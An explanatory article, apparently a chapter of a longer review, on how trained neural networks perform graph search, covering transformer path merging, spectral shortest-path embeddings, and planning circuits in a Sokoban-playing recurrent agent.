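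The direction of merging was less consistent in the network trained on look-aheads up to 12. Most merges in layers 1 and 4 collected ancestors, while most in layers 2 and 3 collected descendants. Saparov and colleagues suggest that the direction depends on a network's random initial weights, but the two networks also had different training data, and two networks are too few to separate these causes. The second network doesn't fit the usual division of search procedures into forward, backward and bidirectional, because it mixes directions from layer to layer, at vertices all along the path.

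### A textbook algorithm for parallel computers

The doubling scheme doesn't appear among the search methods in an introductory AI textbook, but it has close relatives in the literature on parallel algorithms. One can write a graph as a matrix A, with a 1 in row i and column j if there is an edge from i to j, and 1s along the diagonal so that every vertex reaches itself. Multiplying the matrix by itself gives

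$$(A^2)_{ij} = \sum_m A_{im}A_{mj}$$

A term in this sum is 1 if i reaches some vertex m in at most one step and m reaches j in at most one step, so the entry is positive exactly when j is within two steps of i. Squaring the result gives A⁴, which covers four steps, and squaring again gives A⁸. For the nine-vertex chain, the entry in row 1 and column 9 becomes positive after the third squaring. Each row of the matrix represents the reachable set of one vertex, so each squaring performs every possible merge at once. Pointer jumping, discussed earlier for the tree network, uses the same idea for linked lists.

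Breadth-first search makes sense for single-processor programs because it does less work. On the chain, breadth-first search from vertex 1 looks up eight edges, while the doubling scheme fills nine sets with a total of 45 entries, most of them irrelevant to the question. Squaring a nine-by-nine matrix in the ordinary way takes 729 multiplications. The doubling scheme makes sense for a transformer, which has few layers but compares all pairs of positions anyway, because it takes fewer rounds despite the extra work.

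Theoretical results also support this kind of solution. *Transformers Can Learn Connectivity in Some Graphs but Not Others* (2025) summarises earlier studies as suggesting that a number of layers logarithmic in the graph's size is both necessary and sufficient to decide connectivity. Moving a frontier one edge per layer would need far more layers.

*Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* (2025) makes the link with matrix powers explicit for a simplified transformer. Each layer can triple the distance covered, so L layers suffice for every graph whose diameter, the greatest distance between connected vertices, is at most 3^L. The tripling is possible because attention compares positions. Suppose that every vertex stores the set of vertices within m steps and that edges run both ways. Two vertices have overlapping sets if they are at most 2m steps apart. If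 each adds the other's set to its own, its set can then include vertices up to 2m + m = 3m steps away. The proof uses weights set by hand, so it shows only that such a network exists. In the paper's results on training, graphs within the diameter limit lead the network to the algorithm, whereas graphs beyond it push the network towards a heuristic.

In its idealised form, path merging is repeated squaring with sets in place of matrix rows. Whether the network of Saparov and colleagues matches a textbook algorithm therefore depends on whether the textbook includes repeated squaring.

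### Merges that fall short of doubling

The trained networks do not carry out the ideal scheme, however. Saparov and colleagues call a merge maximal if it combines the largest reachable sets available at that layer. Suppose vertex 1 holds {1, 2} and takes in a set stored at vertex 2. It gains vertex 3 if that set is {2, 3}, but nothing if the set is only {2}. The team found that the share of maximal merges was notably below 1.

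They explain this by a lack of pressure during training to make each merge as large as possible. Six layers of full doubling would cover 32 steps, but no example needed more than 20. A network with spare layers can therefore use smaller merges and get the same low error, as long as they cover the steps needed.

This also explains the failure at longer look-aheads. A program that squares a reachability matrix for enough rounds to cover 12 steps automatically covers 16, and with six rounds like those in the table it covers 32. The network trained on look-aheads up to 12 stopped at 14. Suppose, as an invented example, that its fifth layer merges sets that cover eight steps with sets that cover only four. The result covers 12 steps, which is all that training required, so using eight-step sets for both would not improve the network's performance on the training data.

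So a researcher who identified the algorithm from its general shape and predicted the network's behaviour from the textbook version would badly misjudge the range of problems it can solve. The network repeats a familiar operation, but how much each repetition contributes was fitted to the training data.

The network's procedure can also differ from repeated squaring on branching graphs. For each vertex, repeated squaring merges the reachable sets of all the vertices it can already reach, so it never loses a branch. The paper describes attention as copying from a vertex at the edge of the current set. If the set has several such vertices in different directions and attention selects only some of them, the merged set will be incomplete. This may not matter on the correct path, because the network needs only enough merges to connect the start to the goal.

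### Reconstructing the computation from 2,000 inputs

Brinkmann and colleagues had tested hypotheses about individual attention heads. Saparov and colleagues instead reconstructed a computation graph for each input, showing which positions passed information to which others and what that information was. They applied the method to 2,000 input graphs that the networks had not trained on, 100 for each look-ahead.

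The researchers first ran the network normally, then changed its attention weights one at a time, setting each to zero and, in a separate test, raising it to the largest value in its row. They tested raised weights because some heads attend to every position except one, and the low weight carries the information. If a change in the last layer lowered the logit of the network's answer by more than 0.4, they marked that connection as important. In earlier layers, they also marked a connection if changing its weight noticeably altered an important connection in the last layer. With 128 positions and six layers, this required testing about 82,000 weights for every input.

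The team next investigated why each important connection formed. They replaced a vertex number throughout the input with an unused number, or blanked out the code for one position, and recomputed the match between the two positions that the connection joins. If the match changed enough, the connection depended on that vertex or position, so the vectors being compared had to contain information about it.

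Finally, the team worked up from the input. At the start, each position contains only its own token and place in the sequence. A connection is explainable if the positions at both ends already contain everything it depends on. The receiving position then contains the combined information. The team kept only the explainable connections that led to the output through other explainable ones.

They then sorted the remaining connections into two types, merges of two paths and copies from a vertex that the start or the goal can reach, and discarded the rest. They counted an input as explained by path merging if, for every vertex on the route from the start to the goal, an unbroken series of merges led from that vertex's token in the first layer to the last position in the last layer.

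One objection is that a procedure that keeps only merges can hardly find anything else. In a network with thousands of connections per input, some might fit the description by chance, or the network might compute its answer mainly in another way, with the merges contributing only a little.

As a control, the team applied the same procedure to a network with random weights. It did not find the algorithm there, but did find it in almost all inputs to the trained networks, which addresses the concern that the matches arose by chance. The requirement is also strict. At a look-ahead of 20, an input counts only if there is an unbroken series for every vertex on a path of 20 edges.

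The random-network control is less useful for ruling out that the trained network solves the task another way. A random network doesn't solve the task, so it can't show what the analysis would find in a network that solves it differently. A better control would be a network known to use another successful method, such as one with hand-set weights. Saparov and colleagues acknowledge that their networks may use other algorithms or heuristics alongside path merging on some inputs.

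The measurements also do not establish that the vector at a vertex represents a set of reachable vertices. The method shows that the vector at vertex 1 contains information about vertices 2 and 3, and that later attention depends on this information. To confirm that the vector represents reachability, one could exchange the vectors of two vertices that have the same reachable set in otherwise different graphs and check that the output stays the same. This test would be the counterpart of the causal scrubbing that Brinkmann and colleagues used. The copying distances in the first four layers support the reachability interpretation, but they come from one network and one look-ahead.

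### Larger graphs

The team fixed the network at eight layers and, for each maximum graph size, trained 14 copies with different random starting weights on 236 million examples. As the graphs grew, the share of copies that reached 99.5% accuracy on the training data fell almost to zero, which is the result the paper's title refers to.

The difficulty was finding the solution by gradient descent, not a lack of layers. Eight layers of full doubling would cover 128 steps, far more than these graphs require.

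Larger networks did not help in these experiments. On graphs of at most 31 vertices, they solved part of the task and reached a plateau sooner, but the time they took to solve the rest showed no clear relation to their size. The same problem appeared in networks with the position encoding and one-directional attention of current language models, and in networks given the edges as sentences ("If Alex is a wumpus, then Alex is a vumpus").

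The team also let the network work in steps, as a language model does when it writes out its reasoning. In one version, the input included the vertices that a depth-first search had visited so far, and the network had to output the next one. Three layers were enough to learn this at every graph size tested, because no single step requires a long look-ahead. Learning still became harder as the graphs grew. Larger networks learned from fewer examples, but each example took more computation to process, and total computation went up.

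Another version split each step into two tasks, finding a visited vertex that still has an unvisited child and then identifying that child. The networks did well on the first task, but on large graphs they did poorly on the second. This is surprising, since the second task only requires finding an edge from a given vertex to an unvisited one. Long-range search therefore can't be the only source of the difficulty.

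*Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025, concludes from these experiments that larger models will not lead to robust search abilities. The evidence is narrower, since the experiments measure whether small networks converge within a fixed number of examples. The six-layer network that succeeded on graphs of up to 41 vertices had seen 883 million examples, nearly four times as many as the networks in the scaling test, so the failures in that test may partly reflect less training. The paper acknowledges that much larger models might acquire the ability. It also suggests a curriculum that proceeds from easy to hard examples, and looped transformers, which apply the same layers repeatedly.

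Later papers have studied some of these questions in new networks, without re-examining the ones from 2024. *Transformers Can Learn Connectivity in Some Graphs but Not Others* varies model size, the amount of data and the amount of computation. It presents the edges as separate training examples instead of listing them in the input, so a network has to store the graph in its weights. Its results are mixed, as the title indicates, and concern a different ability from the one that Saparov and colleagues tested.

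The suggestion of a curriculum has some theoretical support. *Agentic Transformers Provably Learn to Search via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) analyses a simplified transformer that learns depth-first search in trees by trial and error. Training begins with trees of depth one, which the network soon solves. On deeper trees, however, it doesn't reliably move back up after trying all the children of an inner vertex. It learns to do this in a second stage of training, on trees of depth two with most of the weights frozen, and can then search deeper trees than any it trained on. The result assumes idealised vectors for the vertices. It also covers only trees, where no two routes lead to the same vertex, so it doesn't directly address the graphs on which the 2024 networks failed.

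### How much each further layer adds

Ma and Sojoudi (2026), in *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search*, give a precise account of what depth can buy in directed graphs. Their transformer performs depth-first search and writes out every move, including the moves back. Before each move it also looks ahead. If some unvisited child of the current vertex can reach the goal within a fixed number of steps, it goes to such a child; otherwise it follows the ordinary depth-first rule. They prove that for every k ≥ 3 there is a transformer with k layers and a look-ahead of

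$$1 + 2^{k-3}$$

The first layer copies the ends of each edge to where later layers need them, and the second collects each vertex's immediate neighbours. Each of the following k−3 layers then doubles the radius of the stored sets. If R_r(u) is the set of vertices within r steps of u, such a layer computes

$$R_{2r}(u) = \bigcup_{a \in R_r(u)} R_r(a)$$

The last layer checks which of the current vertex's unvisited children have the goal in their set. This scheme matches the one Saparov and colleagues found in their trained networks, except that here every merge is maximal and no branch is left out.

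The formula gives a look-ahead of 9 for six layers, 17 for seven and 33 for eight. The trained network of 2024 reached a look-ahead of 20 with six layers. These results are compatible because Ma and Sojoudi prove that their network achieves at least the look-ahead given by the formula, and they do not rule out a better design. Their construction uses three layers for copying, collecting neighbours and the final check. It must also track visited vertices, which the earlier task did not require.

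Ma and Sojoudi's proof about learning covers much less than their construction. It concerns a two-layer network that performs plain depth-first search without look-ahead. The first layer is fixed in advance, and the training data consist of relabelled copies of a single graph. Under these conditions, gradient descent provably produces a network that also works on other graphs. In an experiment with 300 random graphs of 16 vertices, the network eventually chose a valid move in all 64,325 search states tested. They have no corresponding theorem for the layers that double the radius. The best evidence that gradient descent can find such layers still comes from the networks that Saparov and colleagues analyzed, where it found an uneven version.

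Even when merged perfectly, reachable sets don't show which of two vertices is closer to the goal. In an example from Ma and Sojoudi, a vertex u has edges to v and to the goal g, and v also has an edge to g. With a look-ahead of 2, both v and g pass the test. If v comes first in the fixed order, the network goes to v and needs two moves, although the goal was one edge away. Training didn't penalize the 2024 networks for such detours, since any vertex on any path to the goal counted as correct. A network that has to output shortest paths needs to compare distances.

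## Choosing steps by distance in an embedding: a transformer trained on shortest paths

In *Spectral Journey*, Cohen, Gromov and colleagues (2025) trained transformers to output a shortest path between two vertices of a graph, one vertex at a time. Each input lists the graph's edges, followed by the source and the target. The graphs are connected and undirected, have 3 to 10 vertices, and may contain cycles.

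The networks have two layers, with one to eight attention heads per layer and vectors of 512 numbers. One-layer networks could not learn the task. There are about 12 million structurally different graphs of this size. The team drew about a million training examples from 80% of them and 500,000 test examples from the rest, and shuffled the edges and vertex labels. The two-layer networks reached 99.42% accuracy on the unseen graphs.

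Two layers seem too few for the procedures in the earlier networks. A shortest path here can have nine edges, but merging sets of reachable vertices covers only two steps after two layers. The two-layer transformer that Ma and Sojoudi constructed performs only plain depth-first search, without look-ahead. The course of training also suggests that this network uses a different method. It first learned paths with a single edge, and then its accuracy rose on all longer paths at the same time. A procedure that searched outward step by step would presumably have learned short paths before long ones.

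### Turning edges into points with coordinates

Cohen and colleagues propose that the network embeds every edge in a space so that edges close together in the graph are also close together in the embedding, then moves along whichever edge is nearest to the target in that space.

The positions come from the line graph, which has one point for every edge of the original graph and links two points if their edges share a vertex. For the path 1–2–3–4–5, the line graph is a chain of four points: 12, 23, 34 and 45.

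The next step is to write the line graph as a matrix. Cohen and colleagues used the normalized Laplacian, which has a row and a column for every point:

$$\bar L_{ij} = \begin{cases} 1 & i = j \\ -1/\sqrt{d_i d_j} & i \text{ and } j \text{ linked} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here d is a point's degree, the number of points linked to it. An eigenvector of this matrix is a list of numbers, one per point, that the matrix merely multiplies by a constant, the eigenvalue λ. For an eigenvector f of length 1,

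$$\lambda = \sum_{i \sim j} \left( \frac{f_i}{\sqrt{d_i}} - \frac{f_j}{\sqrt{d_j}} \right)^2$$

where the sum runs over all linked pairs. A small eigenvalue therefore means that linked points have similar numbers, apart from the correction for degree. The smallest eigenvalue is always zero, and its eigenvector depends only on the degrees, so it contains no information about location. The eigenvector with the second-smallest eigenvalue, the Fiedler vector, spreads the points out while keeping neighbours close. A spectral embedding takes each point's coordinates from the Fiedler vector and, if more are needed, from the eigenvectors that follow it.

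For the chain of four points, the matrix is

$$\bar L = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -0.71 & 0 & 0 \\ -0.71 & 1 & -0.5 & 0 \\ 0 & -0.5 & 1 & -0.71 \\ 0 & 0 & -0.71 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

and the Fiedler vector is (0.58, 0.41, −0.41, −0.58), with eigenvalue 0.5. In the first row, for example, 0.58 − 0.71 × 0.41 gives 0.29, half of 0.58. The four edges now lie on a line in the same order as in the graph.

### The Spectral Line Navigator

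Cohen and colleagues turned this idea into a stand-alone program, the Spectral Line Navigator, which runs without the neural network. It first computes the coordinates of all edges, then starts at the source and repeats three steps until it reaches the target:

1. Collect the coordinates of all edges at the current vertex and of all edges at the target.
2. Compute the distance from each edge in the first group to each edge in the second.
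3. Find the pair with the smallest distance, and move along that pair's edge at the current vertex.

On the five-vertex path, with source 1 and target 5, the only edge at the target is 45:

| Current vertex | Distances to edge 45 | Move to |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12: 1.15 | 2 |
| 2 | 12: 1.15; 23: 0.99 | 3 |
| 3 | 23: 0.99; 34: 0.17 | 4 |
| 4 | 34: 0.17; 45: 0 | 5 |

In a cycle of five vertices, two routes connect any pair of vertices. The line graph is also a cycle of five, and its first two useful eigenvectors place the edges at the corners of a regular pentagon. Edges that share a vertex are 0.74 apart, and all other pairs are 1.20 apart. From vertex 1 to vertex 3, the short route goes through 2 and the long one through 5 and 4. Edge 12 is 0.74 from edge 23, which touches the target, while edge 51 is 1.20 from both edges that touch the target, so the program correctly moves to 2.

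The team inferred the first step from attention patterns in the network's second layer. In the input, a marker token follows each edge. When the network chooses the next vertex, one head attends mainly to the markers of edges at the current vertex, and another to those of edges at the target. In the four-head network, the first of these heads had an average normalized attention of 0.75 on the current vertex's edges and 0.03 on other edges. The contrast was much weaker in the two-head network. The team picked out these heads by eye, using paths of at least four vertices. They suggest that the network may look up the answer when source and target share an edge.

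### How well the program describes the network

Cohen and colleagues tested whether the network's edge vectors resemble spectral coordinates. They reduced the vectors at the markers after layer 1 to their main directions of variation, then compared the distances between edges in this reduced space with those in the spectral embedding. Over 10,000 test examples, the best cosine similarity between the two sets of distances, where 1 is a perfect match, was 0.91 to 0.93 for networks with one, two or four heads, using four eigenvectors. For eight heads it was 0.83. The one-head network matched most closely, although it cannot have separate heads for the current vertex and the target.

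These figures are high, but any embedding that puts neighbouring edges close together would probably resemble the spectral one to some extent, especially on graphs this small. The paper includes no comparison with a simpler measure, such as the number of steps between two edges.

The order of the input creates a more serious problem, because each marker can draw only on edges that come before it in the list. If the edges at the source and the target come first, their markers cannot reflect how later edges connect them. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that the match can't be perfect for this reason, and they averaged the distances over 100 random reorderings and relabellings of each graph. The similarity scores therefore describe an average that the network doesn't have in any single run. Since the network still succeeds on randomly ordered lists, it presumably also uses information from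 other positions, and some of its heads do attend to other tokens.

It is also unclear how the first layer could compute such coordinates. Every marker enters the layer as the same vector, so attention cannot pick out the edges that share a vertex with the marker's own edge, and the MLP would have to compute how the edges connect. The program's second and third steps, which compute and compare distances, also have no visible counterpart in the network. The program needs a separate distance for every pair, but an attention head returns a weighted mix of the vectors it attends to.

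The program on its own reached 99.32% on the test set, almost the same as the network, but its accuracy depends on how many eigenvectors it uses. The Fiedler vector alone was enough for roughly 80% of the graphs, and the team used more for the others. The paper gives no rule for choosing the number in advance, and its chart shows how many each graph needed. The 99.32% therefore appears to include every graph the program solved with any number of eigenvectors, which gives it several attempts at each graph.

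The useful information about distance comes from favouring the eigenvectors with small eigenvalues, so the number included matters, and more is not always better. If all of them are included, even the one for eigenvalue zero, any two edges are exactly √2 apart, because their coordinates are rows of an orthogonal matrix. Leaving out the eigenvector for eigenvalue zero restores only small differences, which depend on degree.

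Similar accuracy is also weak evidence of a similar method, since any two good solvers would agree on most graphs. A better test would be whether the program and the network choose the same route when several are equally short, or fail on the same graphs. The network failed most often when many paths were only slightly longer than the shortest. Approximate distances would be expected to produce this pattern, but so would most other approximate methods.

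A graph with 10 vertices has at most 45 edges, so Cohen and colleagues predicted that a network would need vectors longer than 45 numbers to represent the whole Laplacian of the line graph. Networks with vectors of 64 numbers or more learned the task, while one with 32 failed. The smaller network did learn when the graphs had at most 15 or 25 edges, but not when the limit was 35. These results support the idea that the network stores something about every edge. They do not show that it stores spectral coordinates, because a plain list of the edges would also need more room as graphs grow.

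The evidence is mostly correlational. Cohen and colleagues did not patch or ablate activations. A direct test would shift one edge's vector towards the target's edges in the embedding and check whether the network then chose that edge. Until someone does this, the Spectral Line Navigator is best seen as a program that solves the same task using similar distances, and a plausible but incomplete account of the network.

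### When the nearest edge leads the wrong way

A path with seven vertices is enough to defeat the program as the paper states it. Up to a common factor, the Fiedler vector gives the six edges the coordinates

$$1,\quad 1.14,\quad 0.44,\quad -0.44,\quad -1.14,\quad -1$$

Suppose the source is vertex 1 and the target is vertex 7, whose only edge has the coordinate −1. From vertex 1, the program can only move to vertex 2. There, edge 12 is 2 away from the target's edge and edge 23 is 2.14 away, so the program goes back to vertex 1 and never gets past vertex 2. It doesn't reach the target with two, three or four eigenvectors either.

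The end edges have only one neighbour in the line graph, and the normalized Laplacian shrinks the coordinates of low-degree points. Steinerberger (2020) warns about this effect in *A Spectral Approach to the Shortest Path Problem*, which Cohen and colleagues cite as a related method, and divides each point's coordinate by the square root of the point's degree. The coordinates then become 1, 0.81, 0.31, −0.31, −0.81 and −1, and the program goes straight to the target.

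Forbidding the program to return to the previous vertex would also fix this example. The network may do something similar, because the head for the current vertex attends less to the edge the path just used. Cohen and colleagues interpret this as a way to avoid turning back, but they do not include it in their three steps.

Steinerberger's own method works on vertices. For each target u, it computes a new function φ that is zero at u and otherwise varies as little as possible between neighbours:

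$$\phi = \arg\min_{f(u)=0,\ f\neq 0} \frac{\sum_{(v,w)\in E}\left(f(v)-f(w)\right)^2}{\sum_v f(v)^2}$$

The method then always moves to the neighbour with the smallest value. Steinerberger proved that it always reaches the target and that on trees it takes the shortest path. On other graphs it can take a longer one. In one of his examples, it takes 22 steps when the shortest path has 17, although its paths on that graph are only 0.08 steps too long on average.

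Yancey and Yancey (2020), in *Remarks on the Spectral Approach to Finding Short Paths*, constructed much worse cases, families of graphs in which two vertices remain a bounded distance apart while the spectral path between them grows without limit. These results do not apply directly to the Spectral Line Navigator, which embeds edges and uses the same coordinates for every target, but they show that good average performance on small graphs does little to rule out large errors on specially structured ones.

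### Networks that memorise a single graph

Khona, Okawa and colleagues (2024) had already found a similar rule in a simpler setting, described in *Towards an Understanding of Stepwise Inference in Transformers*. They trained networks on paths through one fixed directed graph with 200 vertices. The input contained only the goal and the path so far, so the network had to store the graph in its weights. Any valid path counted as correct.

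In a network with a single attention layer and no MLP, attention concentrated on the goal and the current vertex. Khona and colleagues therefore reduced the computation to

$$x_{\text{next}} = \arg\max_x\ e_x \cdot (v_{\text{goal}} + v_{\text{current}})$$

where e is the vector for a possible next vertex, and the two v's are the vectors that attention reads from the goal and the current vertex. The product with the current vertex's vector can favour vertices that an edge leads to, and the product with the goal's vector can favour those close to the goal. The second product did tend to fall as the distance to the goal increased, which also explains why the network preferred short paths.

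This simplified rule found valid paths for 99.8% of 500 new pairs of vertices, compared with 99.6% for the full network. More than 75% of its paths were identical to the network's. This is better evidence than Cohen and colleagues have for their program, because the rule uses the trained network's own vectors and discards everything else. The result shows that those vectors are sufficient for the task, though only in a deliberately minimal network.

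In *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2025) returned to the star-shaped graphs on which Bachmann and Nagarajan's networks had done no better than guessing. This time the network memorised the edges of one large star instead of reading a new graph from each input, and it found the path to tips whose full paths had not appeared in training. They explain this by saying that the vectors for the vertices come to reflect distances across the whole graph, so a task that seemed to require following many edges in sequence needs only a single comparison. In a simplified model without intermediate layers, the vectors correspond to eigenvectors of the graph's Laplacian. This kind of arrangement appears even when the network trains only on single edges, and the paper leaves open why training favours it over a plain lookup table.

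When the graph is stored in the weights, training can build up the coordinates over many examples. Cohen and colleagues' network has to compute them for a new graph in every forward pass, so their claim is more surprising and the gaps in the evidence for it matter more.

### Greedy search without a frontier

The textbook algorithm closest to the Spectral Line Navigator is greedy best-first search, which works like A* but ignores the length of the path so far and ranks the frontier by h(n) alone. Greedy best-first search keeps the other nodes it has discovered, so it can return to them if the most promising branch is a dead end. The Spectral Line Navigator has no frontier and commits to each move, and a misleading distance can send it on a detour or into a loop.

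The heuristics also come from different places. A route planner might use straight-line distance, which is available before it examines any roads. The Spectral Line Navigator derives its estimates from the whole graph, and most of the work goes into computing them. With perfect distances, moving to the nearest neighbour would always produce a shortest path, just as following the lowest values does after value iteration. (Engineers who design communication networks use a related technique called greedy embedding. They assign coordinates to the nodes so that each node can forward a message to whichever neighbour is closest to its destination.)

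The program compares possible next steps by their distance to a goal, which counts as search under a loose definition. It considers only the edges at the current vertex and never generates a later state or a complete route. If the network works the same way, its activations at the first step need not contain the third or fourth vertex of the path it will output. Cohen and colleagues did not probe the activations for those vertices.

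## Building plans from both ends: an agent that plays Sokoban

An agent that plays the puzzle game Sokoban represents its route in advance, which nobody has shown that the shortest-path network does. Researchers can read from the agent's activations where it will push a box up to 50 moves later, and they can change those activations to redirect the box. The agent is a recurrent network, so it can keep building a plan from one move to the next. Some of the researchers who analysed it call it a mesa-optimizer.

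### The game and the agent

In Sokoban, the agent walks around a walled grid and pushes boxes onto target squares. It pushes a box by stepping into it, and it cannot pull boxes or push two at once. A box pushed into a corner cannot be moved again, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. The general game is PSPACE-complete, so it is at least as hard as any problem solvable with memory polynomial in the input size. Most levels in this research have four boxes, four targets and a playable area of eight by eight squares.

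Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) introduced the agent's architecture, the Deep Repeating ConvLSTM (DRC), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*. They trained it by reinforcement learning, in which a network tries actions and becomes more likely to repeat those that lead to reward. The training was model-free, meaning they gave the agent no model of the game's rules and no planning program. The model-based agent MuZero, by contrast, runs Monte Carlo tree search on a model of its environment.

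FAR.AI, a research organisation in Berkeley, later trained and released its own copy, which Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) describe in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*. The agent earned 10 points for finishing a level and 1 for putting a box on a target. It lost 1 for taking a box off a target and 0.1 for every step. After two billion steps of training, it solved 99.3% of ordinary test levels and 76.6% of medium-difficulty levels.

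The network's activations form a grid that matches the board. Each of its three layers has 32 channels, and each channel holds one number for every square. A layer updates the grid by convolution, computing the new numbers at each square from those at the square and its eight neighbours, with the same weights everywhere on the board. Information therefore spreads by one square per layer, apart from a shortcut that passes on each channel's average and maximum. Before each move, the three layers run three times, for nine rounds of computation. Each run through all three layers is called a tick. The next move starts from the grid left by the previous one. The network has 1.29 million parameters.

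Guez and colleagues argued that the agent plans, since it learns from relatively little data, copes with new layouts, and does better with more time. In FAR.AI's copy, showing the agent the opening position for six extra steps before it could move raised its success rate by 4.7%. Good heuristics might produce the same behaviour, however, so testing the claim required examining the inside of the network.

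### A test of planning in three parts

*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) sets three conditions for calling an agent a planner. The agent must form plans, which are sequences of possible future actions, and evaluate them by predicting their consequences. The plans must also influence what it does. Older definitions also required an explicit model of the environment, which would have ruled out any model-free agent. Bush and colleagues trained their own DRC agent and tested it against each condition.

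For the first condition, they trained linear probes to predict two things about each square: the direction from which the agent will next step onto it, and the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. Either prediction can also be "never". The probes used only the 32 numbers that one layer holds at one square, yet they did far better than probes that used the same square of the raw board. Adding the eight surrounding squares hardly helped, so the network stores its information about a square at that square. When drawn as arrows on the board, the predictions mostly form connected routes from boxes to targets.

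The team then held the agent still for five steps, which gave it 15 extra ticks, and read the probes after each tick. The F1 scores for both facts rose over this period. Bush and colleagues interpret the rise as an improvement in the plan. But the probes' labels come from the agent's own behaviour, so the scores measure agreement with what the agent later did, and a network that settled early on a bad plan would also score well. The FAR.AI results help support the interpretation, since extra steps made the decoded routes longer as well as more accurate. On levels that the agent solved only with extra time, those steps also stopped it from pushing the first box onto a target too early.

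The agent also learned to make use of delay. It sometimes walks in a circle without touching a box, although every step reduces its reward by 0.1. Giving it six extra steps at the start removed about 75% of the circles in the first five steps. The decoded plan's F1 score also rose faster during circles, by 0.96 points per step compared with 0.60 at comparable moments elsewhere. When Taufeeque and colleagues retrained the network with the option to stand still for a smaller penalty, it replaced many of its circling steps with standing still.

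Bush and colleagues support the second condition, evaluation, with examples. On one level, the arrows first traced an obvious but impossible route and then a longer one that worked. On another, the agent changed which target it would push a box to. In other examples, arrows spread forward from boxes, backward from targets, and along several routes at once, so the team describes the procedure as resembling "parallelized bidirectional search". These examples suggest evaluation, but a plan can change without being scored, since the arrows along a blocked route might simply fade.

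The evidence for the third condition is much stronger. Bush and colleagues built 200 levels (25 designs, each in eight rotated or reflected versions) for each of two experiments. In the first, the agent could take a short or a long way to the part of the board with the boxes. In the second, it could push a box to its target by a short or a long route. Left alone, it took the short one. The team then changed the activations at chosen squares,

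$$g'_{x,y} = g_{x,y} + w_k$$

where *g* holds the layer's numbers at the square (x, y) and *w* is the vector that the probe had learned for answer *k*. They added the vector for "never" along the short route and the vector for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one.

At the third layer, this made the agent solve the level by the longer route in 98.8% of cases for agent routes and 80.6% for box routes. Random vectors of similar size did so in 27.8% and 4.1% of cases. The random result for agent routes varied enormously between vectors, so some random vectors also diverted the agent quite often. The comparison for box routes is clearer, and it shows that the network uses the information the probes read.

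FAR.AI's team repeated the experiment in a harder setting, using similar probes on 24,000 positions from difficult standard levels. Changing a box's next direction worked in 49.3% of cases, or 82.5% if any of the three other directions counted as a success. Many failures were pushes that would have trapped the box. For the agent's own direction, the figures were 7.1% and 20.7%. The agent's route matters only while it is not pushing a box, and Bush and colleagues had designed their levels around a walk of this kind, so the two teams' results for agent routes need not conflict.

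### Channels that hold routes and kernels that extend them

In *Interpreting learned search* (2025), Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues moved from probing FAR.AI's network to studying its weights. (A version appeared at ICLR 2026 as *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*.) They inspected all 96 channels and identified 59 as path channels: 20 for box movements, 10 for agent movements and 29 that combine directions. Of the other 37, 8 mainly mark where things are, 8 hold the next action, and 21 have no clear meaning.

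A path channel stands for a direction, so a high number at a square in a "box right" channel means a box on that square will go right. A route is a chain of squares, each pointing to the next, so a long route needs no more channels than a short one. Two boxes may have to cross the same square in different directions. The network handles this with separate channels for the next ten or so moves and for moves 10 to 50 steps away. Once the first box has passed, the direction for the second moves from a long-term channel to a short-term one.

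Routes begin at both ends. The first kernels (a kernel is the small table of weights that a convolution applies around every square) respond to boxes and targets on the board. They activate squares ahead of a box and squares from which a push would lead to a target. Other kernels then extend these fragments. Let R and D be the values for "box right" and "box down", with x increasing to the right and y increasing downward. Leaving out the network's gates and merging its several channels for each direction, one round of extension looks like this:

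$$R'(x,y) = a\,R(x,y) + b\,R(x-1,y) + c\,R(x+1,y) + d\,D(x,y-1) + s(x,y)$$

The term with *b* extends the route forward. If a box will go right from the square at x−1, it arrives at x, and by default it keeps going right. The term with *c* extends the route backward. If a box will go right from x+1, it must first get there, and a push to the right from x would bring it there. The term with *d* lets a box that arrives from above turn right. The stop signal *s* is negative at walls and targets, which prevents the route from continuing through them. The weights for going straight are larger than those for turning, so a route normally turns only where it can't continue straight.

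Taufeeque and colleagues call these kernels a transition model, the part of a planner that encodes what each action does. The description fits in a narrow sense, since the weights encode that a push to the right moves a box one square to the right, but they cover only one box at a time. Agent channels copy the box's route, shifted one square to where the agent must stand to push. They then build a path from the agent to the box in much the same way.

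Other channels extract the action at the agent's current square and spread it over the whole board, where the output layers read it. The team tested these channel labels on 10,000 moves by editing channels to force a different action. Edits to the next-action channels succeeded about 99% of the time, and edits to the box and agent channels succeeded 88.1% of the time.

### Two equally good routes

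In one constructed level, the target is below and to the right of the box. Two routes are equally good: down then right, and right then down. Both routes are visible by the second tick of the first step, because the first kernels produce straight segments from the box and from the target. On the box's square, "down" and "right" have similar values.

Kernels between the short-term channels then force a choice. Each direction reinforces itself and reduces the others on the same square, an arrangement that Taufeeque and colleagues call winner-takes-all. With invented weights, the two values on the box's square might change as follows in each round:

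$$D' = 1.5\,D - 0.5\,R \qquad R' = 1.4\,R - 0.5\,D$$

| Round | Down | Right |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 0.53 | 0.38 |
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.27 |
| 4 | 0.76 | 0.08 |

"Down" reinforces itself slightly more strongly than "right" does, and this is enough to eliminate "right". In the real network, too, "down" has the larger weight and wins. Setting the kernels between the two channels to zero left both routes active. This is good causal evidence for the mechanism, although it comes from a single level.

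The box's square settled on "down" at the last tick of the second step, while the kernels kept extending the routes into the third step. So the network chose a direction at the first square before it had finished building the routes, rather than comparing two complete plans.

### Backing out of a dead end

The extension kernels carry negative values as readily as positive ones. For example, in a larger level of 20 by 20 squares, the route extended backward from the target to a junction where it could continue straight up or turn. It continued straight because that branch had larger weights. Further up it met a wall, turned, and met another wall.

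The second wall produced a strong negative value, which spread back along the branch one square at a time and weakened the direction that had been active at the junction. The other direction then became active, and the new branch connected with the route coming from the box. When Taufeeque and colleagues forced the values at the wall to be positive, the network kept the blocked branch and planned a route straight through the wall.

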